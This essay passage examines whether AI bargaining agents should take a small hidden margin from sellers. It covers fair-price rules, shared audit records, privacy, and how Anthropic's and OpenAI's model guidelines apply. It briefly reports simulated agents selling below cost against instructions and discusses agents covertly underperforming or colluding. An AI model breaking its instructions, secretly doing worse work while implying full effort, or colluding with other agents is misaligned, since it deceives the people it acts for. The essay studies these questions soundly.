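To split the surplus equally, the program needs both sides' limits. It has the company's maximum of $24, but only the seller knows that she would accept $16. Asking her doesn't help much, because if she knows that the company splits the difference, she can claim a minimum of $20 and get $22.

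When software sells on a seller's behalf, the prices it accepts are also weak evidence of the lowest price she would accept. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the selling agents had instructions never to sell below cost, yet the weakest of them did so about 8% of the time.

The company can hardly claim not to know these minimums, though, because it makes its extra 40 cents by predicting them. A program that can find the lowest price a seller will take can also calculate the price halfway between that price and $24.

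A more serious problem is that splitting each surplus separately pays the neediest people least. A seller who needs cash today might accept $10 and would get $17, halfway between that and $24. A seller of the same item who is in no hurry and wants at least $18 would get $21. Paying everyone the same price for the same item avoids this, and the company needs to know only what such items normally sell for. This rule is closer to Wertheimer's test of a competitive market than to an equal split, but both give $20 in the running example.

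The price data should come from outside the company. If the program learned the normal price from its own purchases, it would treat this year's $19.60 as next year's fair price, and another 40 cents off would bring the price down to $19.20.

### What one copy of the program can see

The company makes about 13,700 purchases a day, and an AI agent could run a separate copy for each one. Each copy would see only its own deal. It could stay within a limit per deal or aim at the fair price, but it couldn't tell whether the company had already taken $1 from this seller or $500,000 from all sellers that year.

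The two caps therefore need a record that all the copies share. The company has one, and an outside auditor could check a sample of it. A few hundred purchases would usually be enough to reveal a consistent bias. For the check to work, the program must record its estimate of each item's value before bargaining starts. Otherwise the company could lower the estimates afterwards to match what it paid.

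A cap per person also requires the company to recognise returning sellers, which privacy rules may prevent. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents acting for people online should disclose whom they act for. But they suggest that where a person could have stayed anonymous, her agent should normally show only that somebody has authorised it. A company that knew only this couldn't add up her losses across deals.

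The shared record also covers only the company's own deals. If the person with 2,000 deals sells to 500 companies, only her own records show the full $800. The developer of a model that many of these companies use may be able to see part of the pattern. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and plays a large part in training them, mentions that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that single conversations may not reveal. But a conversation that ends in a sale at $19.60 doesn't show that the item was worth $20.

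### What AI developers tell their models

Even without a shared record, a copy could ask what would happen if every copy did as it does. Anthropic recommends a similar exercise for answering requests. Because many people send Claude the same message, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", so Claude should imagine 1,000 people sending the message and look for the best response to all of them. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, so it is probably fine to tell them. Anthropic adds that thinking this way can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

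A bargaining agent could imagine 1,000 sellers instead. Taking 40 cents from each costs them $400 in total, and an agent that knew the size of the business could work out the $2 million. But the exercise concerns people who ask Claude for something, and mainly the risk that some of them will misuse the answer. Anthropic does not extend it in that passage to people on the other side of a deal, though doing so would be natural.

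Anthropic's list of factors that give a harm more weight gives some support for the extension, because it includes the number of people affected, and Anthropic counts financial harm to third parties. But the list also includes severity, reversibility and consent, and a 40-cent loss looks minor on those points. Someone could therefore use the list to defend the company or to criticise it.

When Claude bargains, Anthropic asks it to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Claude can keep the company's $24 limit private, but it can't invent a rival offer, because Anthropic wants it basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. The instruction doesn't limit how much of the surplus Claude may win, so a truthful and courteous agent could follow it and still take 40 cents from every seller.

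A seller may get more protection if she talks to the company's agent directly. Anthropic wants Claude to act on behalf of both operators, the businesses that deploy it, and users, the people who write to it in those businesses' products. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against "users' basic interests".

By these definitions, a seller who types into a chat on the company's own website appears to be a user, while one who haggles with the same agent on an outside marketplace is only the other party. She loses 40 cents either way, and such a small loss probably doesn't affect her basic interests.

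OpenAI's corresponding document, the *Model Spec* (2025), contains both root-level rules and weaker defaults that users, or the developers who build products on the models, can override. If OpenAI made fair splitting a default, a company that wanted the 40 cents could override it. OpenAI also acknowledges that it can't deal with every risk through the model's behaviour alone. A total built up over millions of separate deals is one example, since even a well-behaved copy of the model can't detect it.

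OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand why an AI treats them as it does and be able to question it when something seems unfair. That supports telling sellers about the tilt, because a seller can't question a shortfall she doesn't know about. But the argument is about making models' behaviour clear to the public, and a seller could read every published rule for a model without learning what pricing instructions the resale company had added.

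### Loyalty and competition

The company could object that it is entitled to an agent that bargains for it, and that a fair-minded agent would be working for the other side. This objection is strong against an agent that secretly holds back. Anthropic does not allow Claude to do this. Claude may decline to help with part of a task, but it must not do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Vendors should likewise tell companies, before they buy the agent, that it aims at the fair price.

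Open restraint is easier to defend. Legally, agents owe their principals loyalty, care and obedience, but Pattison and colleagues point out that an agent only exercises rights its principal already has. A company with no right to an unfair share can't acquire one by sending software to collect it, but if the company may haggle for the extra 40 cents, so may its agent. So the duty of loyalty doesn't settle whether taking the extra money is wrong.

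Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break safety codes that protect other people. The comparison helps explain why a loyal agent can have limits. But a contractor can look up the building code, which every other contractor must also obey, and no such code requires the company to pay $20.

A company that pays fairly may also fall behind one that doesn't. The fair company should attract more sellers if they compare offers, but if they don't, a rival that pays $19.60 has an extra 40 cents per item to spend on advertising or on lower prices for its own customers. Vendors of these agents face the same pressure, since a company of this size would gain up to $2 million a year by switching from a restrained agent to an unrestrained one.

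However, taking more from each deal doesn't always increase total profit. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate as a seller but completed too few deals to lead in total profit. GPT-3.5 completed many deals on thin margins and earned the least. GPT-4.1 balanced profit rate with number of deals and earned about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5.

When the tilt is only 2% and the other side can't see it, few deals would fall through, so restraint does cost money. An audit or disclosure requirement for all competitors would remove most of the disadvantage. At present margins, the resale company doesn't need to wait for one, since it would still make $20 million a year at the fair price. A company whose rivals had already pushed its profit down to 40 cents an item would have a better excuse for waiting. If it alone paid the full price, it might close, leaving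 its sellers with one fewer buyer.

### Better agents for the sellers

Other proposals would strengthen the weaker side instead of restraining the stronger one. Pattison and colleagues mention two. Krier (2025) suggests baseline services, which would give everybody at least a basic agent. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) and Chan and colleagues (2025) propose credentials that would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. Pattison and colleagues don't expect an easy solution.

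A basic agent would reduce the loss per deal, and therefore every total. If it halved the tilt to 20 cents, the company would take $1 million a year and the person with 2,000 deals would lose $400. Unlike a cap at each company, the agent would help her even if her deals were with 500 different companies. It would save an ordinary seller only $1 a year, so she probably wouldn't pay for it unless it also did other things for her.

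People who sell to companies, like those in the running example, may benefit more from a good agent than people who buy from them. Zhu and colleagues measured the discount that buyers got from the list price. Changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved it by only 2.6.

A basic agent would probably still lose to a better one. The same researchers tested six versions of one model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (a measure of size), and the larger versions generally got better deals in both roles.

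Matching agents by ability would remove that gap. It should recover most of what people with weak agents lost in the simulations, which would reduce the loss per deal, the loss per person and the taker's total gain. It would do less about the resale company's advantage, which comes from knowing how millions of earlier sellers behaved. Even if both sides used the same model, the side with that information would still bargain better.

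Matching could also leave sellers who have weak agents without a buyer. If the company's agent isn't allowed to deal with a seller's agent and nobody else wants her item, she loses the $3.60 she would have gained, nine times the 40 cents the rule was meant to save her. The company could avoid this by using a weaker agent for such sellers, but it would need a reason to do so.

Sellers' agents could also work together. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could identify grievances their users share and coordinate complaints. If eighty agents pooled their owners' records of five sales each, they would have the 400 or so needed to detect the tilt, which otherwise only the company and its auditor can see. By cooperating, the agents could also agree to hold out for more than $20, and Pattison and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion.

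For pooling to work, agents must also be able to reach the places where people trade. Many websites forbid automated access, but Pattison and colleagues argue that people should normally be able to send an authorised agent wherever they may go themselves. If the resale company could ban sellers' agents from its site while using its own agents there, sellers would find it much harder to compare what it paid them.
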